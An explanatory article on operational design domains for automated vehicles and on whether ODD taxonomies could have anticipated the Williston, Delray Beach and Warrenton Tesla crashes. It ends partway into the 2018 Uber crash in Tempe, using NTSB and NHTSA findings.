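# Automated-driving crashes caused by things their operating-domain descriptions did not mention

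## What an operating-domain description contains, and how to test a crash against it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a maker has designed a driving automation system to function, such as the types of road, weather, light and traffic. For example, an ODD might include motorways, daylight and light rain but exclude city streets, darkness and snow. Engineers use the ODD to plan tests, and regulators and insurers use it to judge where a vehicle may run. The owner's manual gives drivers a simplified version.

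Since 2016, vehicles controlled by such systems have hit lorries, pedestrians, parked fire engines and other things that an attentive driver would usually have avoided. US federal agencies have investigated many of these crashes and published their findings. In several, the road and weather were ordinary, and the problem seems to have been one particular object or how it appeared to the sensors. Whether an ODD could have helped anyone anticipate such an object depends on what it includes, and people writing ODDs have had standard lists to work from since 2020.

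### Who writes an ODD, and for whom

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives the system's developer the task of writing the ODD. The developer should then compare it with other interested parties' requirements before deployment. Those parties can also write their own ODDs. For example, a city council can include one in its tender for a driverless shuttle service. A manufacturer writes one to tell buyers what the system can and cannot do, and to support its safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the road.

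ISO lets the writer choose the level of detail, but a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. An ODD that allows rainfall without a threshold therefore allows a cloudburst, so a manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain (less than 2.5 mm an hour) should state that limit. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

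The ODD describes a product. ISO calls the real conditions where the product will operate the target operational domain, and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain. An automated vehicle should compare its current conditions with its ODD as it drives, and hand over to a person or stop when it is about to leave the ODD. ISO acknowledges that "an ODD definition will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes" of the real place, and relies on these fallback manoeuvres to deal with the rest. But they work only if the software detects that the vehicle is leaving its ODD. If nobody listed the feature that causes trouble, the software has no value to compare and the vehicle keeps driving.

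### What the standard lists contain

An ODD taxonomy is a standard list of attributes that a writer uses to build an ODD. ISO divides its list into scenery elements (things with a fixed location), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (things that move). Scenery includes the road's type, curves, gradients, lanes, signs, edges and surface, as well as junctions and zones with their own rules or difficulties, such as a school zone or dense foliage that interferes with signals. The environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particulates, illumination and radio connectivity. The dynamic elements are other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

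Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out the same three-part scheme before ISO did, with many measured values. It was written for the British Standards Institution (BSI) and published as PAS 1883. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), this text informed the ISO standard, and BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to that standard. BSI withdrew the 2020 version on 25 March 2025, but it is still worth reading beside the ISO standard because it defines its entries so fully. The entries below bear most directly on crashes.

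| Feature of the scene | Entry in the taxonomy | Values or wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of lane markings | Lane marking | Clear, blurred, none, temporary | ISO; the 2020 British text lists lane marking without values |
| Darkness | Illumination | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, "low-ambient" light between them | Khastgir |
| Street lamps, oncoming headlights | Illumination | Artificial illumination | Khastgir |
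| Position of the sun | Illumination | Height in degrees; in front, behind, left or right | Khastgir |
| Glare | No attribute of its own | Commentary mentions it as a harmful effect of light | Khastgir |
| Fog | Particulates | Mist or fog, with visibility in metres | Khastgir |
| Dust | Particulates | Sand and dust; smoke and pollution separately | Khastgir |
| Kind of road user | Traffic | Agent type, including animals and vulnerable road users | Khastgir |
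| Emergency vehicles | Traffic | Presence of special vehicles, e.g. ambulances or police vehicles | Khastgir |
| Stopped vehicles | Traffic | Parked and stationary vehicles count as traffic | Khastgir |

The weather entries are the most exact. For fog, Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air dims a beam of light to 5% of its original strength, and warns that visibility measures human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. Glare has no entry of its own, but a writer can describe it through the height and direction of the sun. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives two ordinary causes of glare, driving west just before sunset (or east just after sunrise) and the full-beam headlights of oncoming cars, and the British list has an entry related to each.

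The entries for road users are much less detailed. In Khastgir, vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people on mobility scooters, and a special vehicle is either present or absent. The 2020 text has no attribute for a vehicle's colour, shape, load, angle to the road, or how well it stands out from the background. The scope BSI set for the revised guide, in *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes extensions to the ISO list for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, which suggests that BSI found the road-user entries insufficient.

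ISO lets writers add attributes missing from its list if the additions don't conflict with it, and asks them to justify each one and supply an objective way of measuring it. In principle, then, an ODD could have included any feature. A fair test is whether a diligent writer working through the standard list would have reached an item that prompted them to consider the feature.

A little set notation makes clear why the missing lines matter. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats an operational domain as a set of tuples. Take attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each with its own range of possible values. A scene then becomes one tuple (a₁, …, aₙ), such as (motorway, dry, 5,000 lux, cars and lorries), and an ODD is some subset of all the possible tuples. It follows that two scenes with the same n values are the same point in the set, even if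 one of them contains a white lorry against a white sky and the other a red one. No restriction on the listed attributes can let in the second scene and keep out the first. (The same paper objects that ISO and BSI misnamed their lists, which classify operating conditions in general; an ODD is what a maker selects from them.)

How to treat an attribute that a description doesn't mention depends on the format. ASAM, a standards association for the automotive industry, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable format, in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes of definition in the OpenODD concept. Anything the writer does not specify is outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. A writer can choose the mode for the whole document or for each attribute. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains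 with the Pkl Language* (2025), which turns ODDs into code that a computer can check, leaves out the permissive mode for now. Restrictive mode is the cautious choice for whole categories, since a horse is outside the ODD if the list of road users includes only cars, lorries and pedestrians. It helps much less with an unusual member of a listed category, such as an overturned lorry, which still counts as a lorry.

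ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the scenario, which describes what road users do within a scene and when. For example, an ODD may include motorways, while a car hidden in the blind spot on a motorway is part of a scenario. ISO expects testers to derive scenarios from the ODD and to include some in which perception is difficult. Writing these scenarios gives testers another chance to catch a strange object, but only if someone thinks of it.

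### Levels of automation, and who enforces the limits

SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation in its document J3016. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary help. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision, is Level 0 because it acts only briefly. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, or driver-assistance system, does both, but a human must supervise throughout and is still effectively the driver.

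In the standards, a system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while engaged. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Both work only within their operational design domain (ODD), whereas a Level 5 system, which nobody sells, would drive anywhere a human could.

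ISO and BSI wrote mainly for Levels 3 and 4, but a Level 2 system also has an ODD. In a non-binding note, Khastgir advises that drivers should not be able to activate a Level 1 or Level 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met. Makers have often done less, printing the limits in the manual and leaving the driver to observe them.

A system's declared limits are the conditions its maker states for it, whether in a manual, a permit application or company rules for test drivers. Software enforces some of these limits. For example, a car can refuse to engage the system above a certain speed or anywhere except on a stored map of approved motorways. Other limits are stated but not enforced. A manual may advise against using the system on city streets, even though it engages on any street where the camera detects lane lines. A crash on such a street is outside the declared limits, but the vehicle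 did nothing to keep the driver within them. The remedy is to enforce the existing limit, and adding another attribute to the ODD would change little.

Limits on location and speed are easy to enforce because the vehicle measures both, but limits on light are harder. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites measurements from a typical junction with street lamps at night, where the light level easily varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 depending on the position under a lamp. A vehicle could therefore move in and out of a limit set in lux within a few metres. The paper instead describes light in words, based on the time of day and the presence of artificial lighting. A person can apply that description, but it gives the software little information about a dark patch where someone is crossing.

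### How a system recognises an object

Most driving systems use cameras, many add radar, and most driverless taxis also have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system processes the sensor signals in several steps before it brakes, and it can miss an object at any step.

The software first detects an object by marking a region of the sensor data as something that occupies space. It can miss an object that has little contrast with its background or returns only a few laser points. Radar also has trouble with stationary objects, because bridges, signs and manhole covers return echoes too. Designers may filter out such echoes to avoid needless braking, which can also remove the echoes from a stopped car.

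Next the software assigns the object to a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, usually with a neural network trained on many labelled examples. An object unlike those examples may end up in the wrong class, or change class from one moment to the next. Many networks detect and classify in a single pass, so they may fail to detect an object that fits no class.

Tracking links detections of the same object into a track, from which the software works out speed and direction. If the object disappears behind a van, or the software fails to match a new detection with the old one, the track starts again and the estimate of motion is poor for a while. Prediction then uses the object's class and track to estimate where it will be over the next few seconds. A system can classify an object correctly and still get its movement wrong, for instance by predicting that a child at the kerb will wait.

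Finally, the system has to act. Designers set thresholds so that a vehicle does not brake for every shadow, but those thresholds can also delay a necessary stop. In some newer systems, one large network handles most of the processing from camera to steering, so it is hard for an outsider to tell at which step a failure began.

Engineers call this part of driving object and event detection and response (OEDR). Khastgir counts it as a component of the driving task: the system detects, recognises and classifies objects and events, then prepares and carries out a response. Usually, the ODD states where and when a system may drive, and OEDR is what it must do there, although specialists disagree about whether object recognition belongs in an ODD.

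*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper about aircraft that land by camera, points out that engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the operating domain in full. The boundary of an ODD, described in terms such as rain and runway, need not match the boundary of the network's training data. A road vehicle can likewise be well inside its ODD and encounter something that was rare in its own network's training data.

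Another standard, ISO 21448 of 2022, covers systems that cause harm although no part has malfunctioned, because their design or performance was insufficient for the situation. In the standard, a triggering condition is a condition of a scenario that sets off such hazardous behaviour. Low sun behind a traffic light might be one, if it prevents a camera from reading the light. Developers search for triggering conditions before a vehicle goes on sale, and many of these conditions lie inside the ODD. After a crash, the search starts from the damage and works back to the deciding factor, meaning the feature of the scene or object that, on the evidence, made the system fail to recognise or respond to the hazard.

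### What US investigators decide

Two US agencies supply most of the evidence, and neither has the job of finding that factor.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates a small number of road crashes in depth. Its board votes on a probable cause, a formal finding that explains why the crash happened without assigning legal fault. It then issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The probable cause may name an inattentive driver, a company's poor supervision, or a design that let the driver stop paying attention. Because the purpose is to prevent the next crash, the board can settle on such causes without establishing why a camera missed a particular object. Where its engineers obtained the software's records, the explanation is usually in the body of the report or in the supporting technical files.

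The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, opens defect investigations to decide whether a model has a safety defect that calls for a recall. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. Its investigators look for an unreasonable risk across a fleet. They can establish that risk from a dozen similar crashes, even if a slightly different perception error caused each one, and a manufacturer can satisfy the agency with a remedy, such as stricter driver monitoring, that doesn't change what the system can recognize.

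An official finding that names no deciding factor is weak evidence that there was none. For some crashes, the factor is instead inferred from photographs, maps and the vehicle's behaviour, and that inference deserves less confidence than a finding from the vehicle's own records.

### Four questions for a crash

Four questions connect a crash with the operating-domain description.

1. Was the crash inside the declared limits? If it was outside, did the software allow the system to run there anyway?
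2. What was the deciding factor, and how good is the evidence? Published records of what the software computed are best. An explanation from the maker, without the data, is worth less, and a guess from the look of the scene less again.
3. Does the taxonomy name that factor, name only something broader, or omit it?
4. Would restricting some attribute have prevented the crash anyway, as a stand-in for the factor?

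An invented example shows how they work. A driverless delivery van is travelling at 30 km/h along a residential street on a dry, bright afternoon. Its ODD allows minor roads, daylight, light rain, and traffic that includes pedestrians. A man steps off the kerb carrying a tall wardrobe mirror. The mirror hides everything but his shoes, reflects empty road towards the cameras, and deflects the van's laser pulses to one side. The van brakes late and hits him.

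The crash was within every declared limit. Suppose the van's records show no object until the van was 7 m from the man, but the software registered him at 40 m when the scene was repeated without the mirror. That would be good evidence that the mirror was the deciding factor.

The taxonomy has an entry for pedestrians but none for what they carry. Khastgir also lists mirage, because reflections from the road surface can affect the sensors, but that entry concerns the road and not objects on it, such as mirrors. The answer to the third question is therefore that the list names only something broader. If fog had hidden the man instead, the taxonomy would have named the factor specifically.

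The fourth question needs some arithmetic. If the van takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 8.3 m to stop from 30 km/h and about 4.2 m from 20 km/h. It had 7 m. The vehicle's own speed is an attribute in the British list, so an ODD with a limit of 20 km/h on residential streets would have prevented the crash, even if nobody who wrote it had thought about mirrors. Excluding pedestrians would also have prevented it, but would have ruled out every residential street in the delivery area. Almost any crash can be prevented by shrinking the domain far enough, so a yes to the fourth question means little unless one also measures how much ordinary driving the restriction would rule out.

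## Williston, Florida, 2016: a lorry trailer crossing the road

The driver of a Tesla Model S died on 7 May 2016 when the car hit the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, which combines cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. In a blog post quoted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla called this the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving on Autopilot.

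Both the NTSB and NHTSA investigated, so there is far more evidence than for most crashes of this kind. The first explanation to reach the public, a white trailer against a bright sky, has the least supporting evidence.

### The crash

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the fullest reconstruction. The Tesla was heading east on US-27A, a rural road with two lanes in each direction and a wide median. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes, towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the lorry's refrigerated trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit. It passed underneath, lost its roof, and continued for about 275 m through two wire fences and into a utility pole. The lorry driver was unhurt, and police cited him for failing to yield.

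The afternoon was clear and dry. The road was straight and sloped gently down to the junction from a crest to the west. Investigators found no mechanical fault that would have affected either vehicle's handling or braking, and no sign that either driver was tired.

The car's log showed that the driver had raised the cruise speed to 74 mph 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and that he neither braked nor steered afterwards. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. AEB and the forward collision warning were both switched on, but neither operated. Nothing in the log indicated that the software had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

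The driver had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of defect investigation PE16-007, concluded that he should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, or 33.1 m per second, a car travels about 232 m in that time. The NTSB used the position of the crest to calculate a maximum sight distance of 345 m, or 10.4 seconds.

The car could have stopped within either distance. Tesla's cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, about 4.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, the stopping distance from 33.1 m/s is 33.1² ÷ (2 × 4.9), or roughly 112 m. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled another 50 m before braking and stopped with about 70 m to spare.

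### Why the car did not brake

Tesla said in a blog post of 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the "white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". In another sentence, quoted by the University of Waterloo, Tesla mentioned the trailer's high ride height only to explain why the car had gone underneath.

Mobileye, which supplied the car's camera chip, gave a different reason in a statement printed in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system*. It said that the AEB systems of the day were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. It expected that from 2018 its own systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path. On this account, the system was not designed to brake for the crossing trailer, whatever the trailer's colour or the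 brightness of the sky.

Tesla replied that Autopilot did not depend on Mobileye's technology alone. Since January 2016, it said, the car had also braked for anything that interrupted the visible road surface ahead, if the radar returned a consistent echo. At Williston this had failed because of the "high, white side" of the trailer and because the trailer's radar echo would have looked much like that of an overhead road sign, a kind of echo that designers often filter out.

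Mobileye announced in July that it would stop working with Tesla, and Tesla said that Mobileye could not keep up with its product changes. According to Fortune (2016), Mobileye's co-founder, Amnon Shashua, objected to Tesla boasting about Autopilot's abilities while warning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Each company had an interest in blaming the failure on something other than its own work, so neither statement deserves much weight without independent support.

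NHTSA reported that Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip classified targets using a large dataset of images of vehicles from behind, in which the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target. It added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and a crossing lorry moves at right angles to that. Automatic braking also required the camera and the radar to agree.

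The recognition failure was mainly one of classification. The lorry was large, close and in plain daylight, but the software had been trained to recognise vehicles from behind. That training suited the collisions that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was meant to prevent, in which a car runs into the one it is following, but it prepared the software poorly for vehicles crossing at a junction.

Tesla's written answers to NHTSA are consistent with this. The company said that its warning and braking functions were designed to detect slow, slowing and stopped vehicles "moving in the same general direction", and that it had validated AEB for front-to-rear collisions. The agency also asked how the system classified objects on crossing paths, but that answer is redacted in the published copy.

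The best evidence comes from track tests that NHTSA ran shortly after the crash, in which it drove a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 at a realistic artificial vehicle. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively when the target crossed the road ahead or turned across the car's path. Two makers' systems therefore failed in the same way when the target's direction of travel changed, even though NHTSA had not set out to recreate the white trailer or bright sky.

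This was a known weakness across the industry. Researchers on a project for NHTSA ran similar crossing tests and reported in 2011 that the systems could not respond reliably. The target was in view so briefly that the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. The researchers also warned that tuning a system to brake for crossing traffic might make it brake unnecessarily more often. After Williston, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers whether this had changed. None said that its AEB, up to the 2016 model year, was designed to brake for a vehicle on a crossing path.

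The rear-view dataset in NHTSA's account explains why the software did not recognise a vehicle, but does not fully explain why it failed to register any obstacle. The agency noted that, with cruise control on, the Tesla was also meant to avoid stationary objects in its path. The NTSB likewise described a function that braked for objects the camera detected but could not classify as vehicles, as long as the radar detected them too. Tesla had referred to this function in its reply to Mobileye.

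The radar echo may have caused this second function to fail, if Tesla was right about it. The trailer's shape may also have contributed. Its body hung about a metre above the road, so a program that looks for interruptions in the road surface would have found the road still visible underneath, between the lorry's wheels. This explanation is an inference from the trailer's dimensions, and neither agency made it. A third possibility is a lack of contrast between the trailer and the sky, which can be checked against what is known of the scene.

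### The evidence for a bright sky

An image of the crash from the car's camera would have settled the matter. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but the NTSB found that they related to an earlier event. Neither agency's report describes any other image from the camera, so nobody has shown publicly how the trailer appeared in the camera's images or how bright the sky behind it was. Tesla's explanation is plausible, but the company has an interest in the outcome.

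The car's other records, which include speed, steering, braking and warnings, show only that the software had not registered the lorry. Poor contrast, a classifier that had never learned to recognise the sides of trailers, or a radar filter could each have produced the same records. Investigators also had to rely on Tesla to extract and interpret the data, because no commercial tool could read it.

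The evidence about the light is ambiguous. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been following the lorry said that glare was not a problem, so direct sunlight probably did not dazzle the camera. But a sun in that position would also have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a brightly lit white surface can blend into a pale sky. That lack of contrast would be enough for Tesla's explanation to hold, even without glare.

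The slope of the road is harder to reconcile with the explanation that the trailer was hard to see against a bright sky. According to the NTSB, the car was descending a gradient of about 2.15% towards the junction. When the car was 232 m from the lorry, the road under it was about 5 m higher than the road at the junction. If the camera was 1.4 m above the road and the trailer was 4.1 m tall, a usual height for an American trailer, the camera was looking down on the whole lorry, and the background would have been road, fields or trees. The top of the trailer would have risen above the camera's horizon only when the car was within about 130 m, some four seconds before impact.

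This rough estimate treats the slope as uniform and ignores trees, which would have hidden even more of the sky. It suggests that the bright sky cannot explain why the system had not registered the lorry earlier, when there was most room to brake. The sky could still have contributed in the last four seconds, which were probably the most important for detection.

### Delray Beach and Warrenton

If the failure required a bright sky, Autopilot should have handled crossing trailers when the sky was dark. A second fatal crash in Florida provides a test of this.

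At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph on US 441 in Delray Beach, where the limit is 55 mph. A lorry pulled out of a farm's private driveway, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and began to cross the road. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, went underneath and lost its roof. The car's 50-year-old driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* found that he had engaged Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds.

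The weather was clear, but the crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise and four minutes before civil twilight, when there is enough natural light for ordinary outdoor activity. There were no street lamps near the junction. The trailer had reflective tape along its side. A bright sky was therefore not what prevented the system from responding.

This time the cameras had saved video of the approach, and Tesla gave investigators a more informative account. It said the vision system "did not consistently detect and track" the crossing lorry as an object or threat. No camera detection ever matched the radar data. Tesla also told the NTSB that it had not designed the warning and AEB functions to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed.

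The wording implies that the cameras sometimes detected the lorry. If so, the failure also involved tracking and the comparison of data from the two sensors. The Delray Beach car was a 2018 model with eight cameras, built after Tesla and Mobileye had parted, so NHTSA's description of the EyeQ3 and its images may not apply to it. Darkness may also have made detection harder. The Delray Beach crash therefore shows that such a crash can happen without a bright sky, but it doesn't rule out that the sky contributed at Williston.

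It also helps to explain why crossing traffic is so difficult. The lorry was moving at about 11 mph, or 4.9 m/s. The middle of its trailer was roughly 13 m behind its front bumper, so the lorry had been in the car's lane for only about 2.6 seconds when they collided. In that time the Tesla covered some 80 m. Braking at 0.5 g, it would have needed about 97 m to stop. A system that waited until the lane was blocked would therefore have had to brake harder than 0.5 g. To stop more gently, it would have had to predict that the lorry was about to pull out while the lorry was still beside the road. The same calculation cannot be done for Williston, because the tractor unit was moved the day after the crash and the data from its engine computer were no longer available.

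On 19 July 2023, a Tesla Model Y ran under the side of a lorry that was pulling out of a truck stop near Warrenton, Virginia, Associated Press' *US probing Virginia fatal crash involving Tesla* (2023) reported. The Tesla's 57-year-old driver died. The car had been doing 70 mph on US 29, according to Law & Crime. The sheriff's office determined from the car's data that Autopilot had been in use and that the car was speeding. The Independent reported that this was the third fatal crash since 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot had gone under a crossing trailer.

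CDLLife's *Feds to investigate deadly Tesla vs. big rig crash* (2023) gives the time of the July crash at Warrenton as about 6:30 p.m., when it would still have been light. The press reports do not mention the colour of the trailer, the state of the sky or what the cameras detected. The crash repeated the pattern seen at Williston seven years earlier and at Delray Beach, in which a lorry entered or crossed a fast road from the side.

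The lorry's orientation was most likely the deciding factor at Williston. It was side-on and moving across the road, and neither the camera software nor the radar had been designed for that. Track tests and the maker's own description of its system are good evidence for this explanation, although no record from the car shows the failure as it happened. The white paint and the sky may also have contributed.

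### A probable cause, and no defect

Neither agency named this factor in its formal conclusion. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. The board addressed the sensors in its findings instead, stating that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

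NHTSA had closed its own investigation eight months earlier without identifying a defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or AEB. It reasoned that crossing-path collisions were outside the expected capabilities of the system, and that Tesla's AEB was in line with the rest of the industry. The agency also asked Tesla what kinds of misuse it had considered during development, and was satisfied that the company had foreseen inattentive drivers and taken steps to deal with them. It stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

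The two conclusions are compatible because the agencies had different tasks. Autopilot had worked as designed and at least as well as other makers' systems, but a system can do that and still let a driver stop watching the road. NHTSA wrote that a distraction of more than seven seconds was uncommon but foreseeable.

NHTSA found that the car had "performed as designed", which meant that it was never meant to brake for a crossing lorry. Yet Autopilot was available on a road where lorries could cross, a mismatch that matters when deciding what an ODD should contain. In ISO 21448's terms, the crossing trailer was a triggering condition because it exposed a design limit in a car that had not malfunctioned.

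### Whether the crash was inside the declared limits

Tesla described the limits of Autosteer in several ways that were not quite consistent. One passage of the owner's manual limited its use to "highways and limited-access roads". Another, about restricted roads, referred to freeways and highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Tesla also told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings.

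US-27A is not a limited-access road, since side roads, businesses and private drives open directly on to it. But it has a central median, so it would pass the test that Tesla described to NHTSA. The NTSB concluded that the driver had been using Autopilot on a road for which it was not intended. Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report but called the manual's warning ambiguous, because US-27A is arguably a highway. He added that very few owners read the manual.

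The software was less restrictive than the strictest of these statements. Tesla used commercial map data to sort roads into preferred and non-preferred ones, and a centre divider was enough to make US-27A a preferred road. There the driver could set a cruise speed of up to 90 mph, 25 mph above the legal limit. Earlier in the trip he had driven on State Road 24, a two-lane road without a divider. The software treated it as non-preferred and capped the car at 5 mph over the speed limit, but still allowed him to use Autopilot. It allowed Autopilot on any type of road where the camera could detect lane markings.

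The crash was outside the declared limits as the NTSB read them, but arguably inside them as Tesla described them to NHTSA. The conditions were well within those in which the software allowed the system to operate.

A rule restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have prevented this automated-driving crash. Those roads have no crossing traffic, because vehicles join and leave by ramps in the direction of travel. At the Williston junction, the driver would have had to steer for himself, though he might still have crashed. The rule requires knowing only the type of road, not anything about trailers or training images. Road type is a standard attribute in any ODD taxonomy, and the car was already looking it up.

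This is the clearest case so far of an attribute standing in for the deciding factor. The taxonomies have no entry for a vehicle's angle to the road, so a lorry driving ahead of the Tesla and one crossing its path would have been the same point in the set notation introduced earlier. But the standard list does include junctions, and a careful writer considering them would have had to ask how the system handles traffic from the side. The 2015 Model S did not handle such traffic reliably. The NTSB reasoned similarly, suggesting that the maker of a system unable to detect crossing traffic could limit it to roads that have none.

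Neither road on the driver's route was limited-access, so restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have ruled out all 37 minutes of its use on that trip. Tesla would have had little ground to call this unreasonable if it meant the narrower passage in its manual literally. The rule would not have removed the danger entirely, because a trailer can end up sideways across a motorway after an accident, and a system trained to recognise vehicles from behind will be no better at recognising it there.

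A maker could also have stated the limitation itself. NHTSA noted that BMW told owners its cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed some situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle, followed by a general warning that the list was incomplete. BMW's warning describes what the system cannot respond to, so it belongs under object and event detection and response (OEDR) and does not fit naturally in a list of roads and weather. An owner would have learned more about the danger at Williston from that warning than from any of Tesla's statements about highways.

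### The recommendation to enforce limits, and the replies

In September 2017 the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 systems (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to add safeguards that would limit the systems' use to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that makers had done so, and asked two industry associations to pass the request on to their members. It separately called for better ways to tell whether a driver was paying attention, since a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where someone is looking.

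The board also repeated an earlier request for vehicles to broadcast their position and speed to one another by radio. This would have addressed the deciding factor more directly, because a car could receive a lorry's position regardless of how the lorry's side looked to a camera. The board cited a simulation in which such a system, fitted to both vehicles, prevented 19% to 35% of straight crossing-path collisions at junctions. NHTSA had proposed a requirement in January 2017, but only for light vehicles, which would have excluded the lorry.

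In February 2018, NHTSA (2018) replied that it had "no current plans" to develop a method of verifying the safeguards. It preferred to rely on voluntary guidance and to use its powers if it found a defect trend or a system that had not performed as designed. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptably answered. But by NHTSA's own account, Autopilot had performed as designed at Williston. A regulator that waits for a system to depart from its design may never act on a system that is used on roads it was not designed for.

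NHTSA had been closer to the NTSB's view a year earlier. Its closing report on PE16-007 listed factors that designers of Level 2 systems should consider, including restricting the system's availability or performance on roads outside its intended use.

The NTSB refused to close its recommendation to NHTSA and classed the agency's reply as unacceptable. According to the NTSB brief on Delray Beach, by January 2020 the board had rated the responses of five of the six manufacturers acceptable but kept its recommendation to them open. Tesla, the sixth, had sent no official response. In September 2016 it had changed Autopilot so that reminders to hold the wheel came sooner and depended partly on the type of road. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the reminders temporarily lost the use of the system. Drivers could still engage Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

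During the investigation of another fatal crash, Tesla argued that under SAE's J3016, the document that defines the levels of automation, ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. Tesla said an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on both divided and undivided roads.

This argument has some merit, because a person who is watching the road can respond to a crossing lorry even if the car cannot. But it depends on drivers paying attention, which both Florida drivers had failed to do. The NTSB noted that people are poor at monitoring automation, and it read J3016 differently, as calling on makers to define an ODD clearly for their driver-assistance features too. The British taxonomy's advice on Level 2 features supports the NTSB's reading.

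The Delray Beach crash made it harder to treat the disagreement as theoretical. By then, Tesla's manual listed areas with no cross traffic among the conditions for using Autopilot. The five miles of US 441 around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways, and about 100 large vehicles a day used the farm's entrance. The NTSB's statement of probable cause again began with the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. This time it also named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking for such limits. Three years later, the driver near Warrenton was able to use Autopilot at 70 mph on a road that lorries joined from a truck stop.

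## Tempe, Arizona, 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across a road pushing a bicycle. Shepardson, writing for Reuters, called it the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. There is a detailed public record of what the vehicle's software computed in the seconds before the crash, which there isn't for the Tesla in the Williston crash two years earlier.

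The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. Unlike Autopilot, this was an automated driving system (ADS) intended for Level 4. It was still under development, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake hard.

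### The crash

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the Volvo was driving north on N. Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, in the right-hand of two through lanes. It was 9:58 p.m., and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg pushed a bicycle from the wide median across the road, from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 116 m to the north. She wore a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car struck her at 39 mph.

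Nothing blocked the view of the pedestrian. Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer drove the same vehicle towards a colleague who stood near the median holding a bicycle, in dark clothes like the pedestrian's. The driver could see her from 194 m away.

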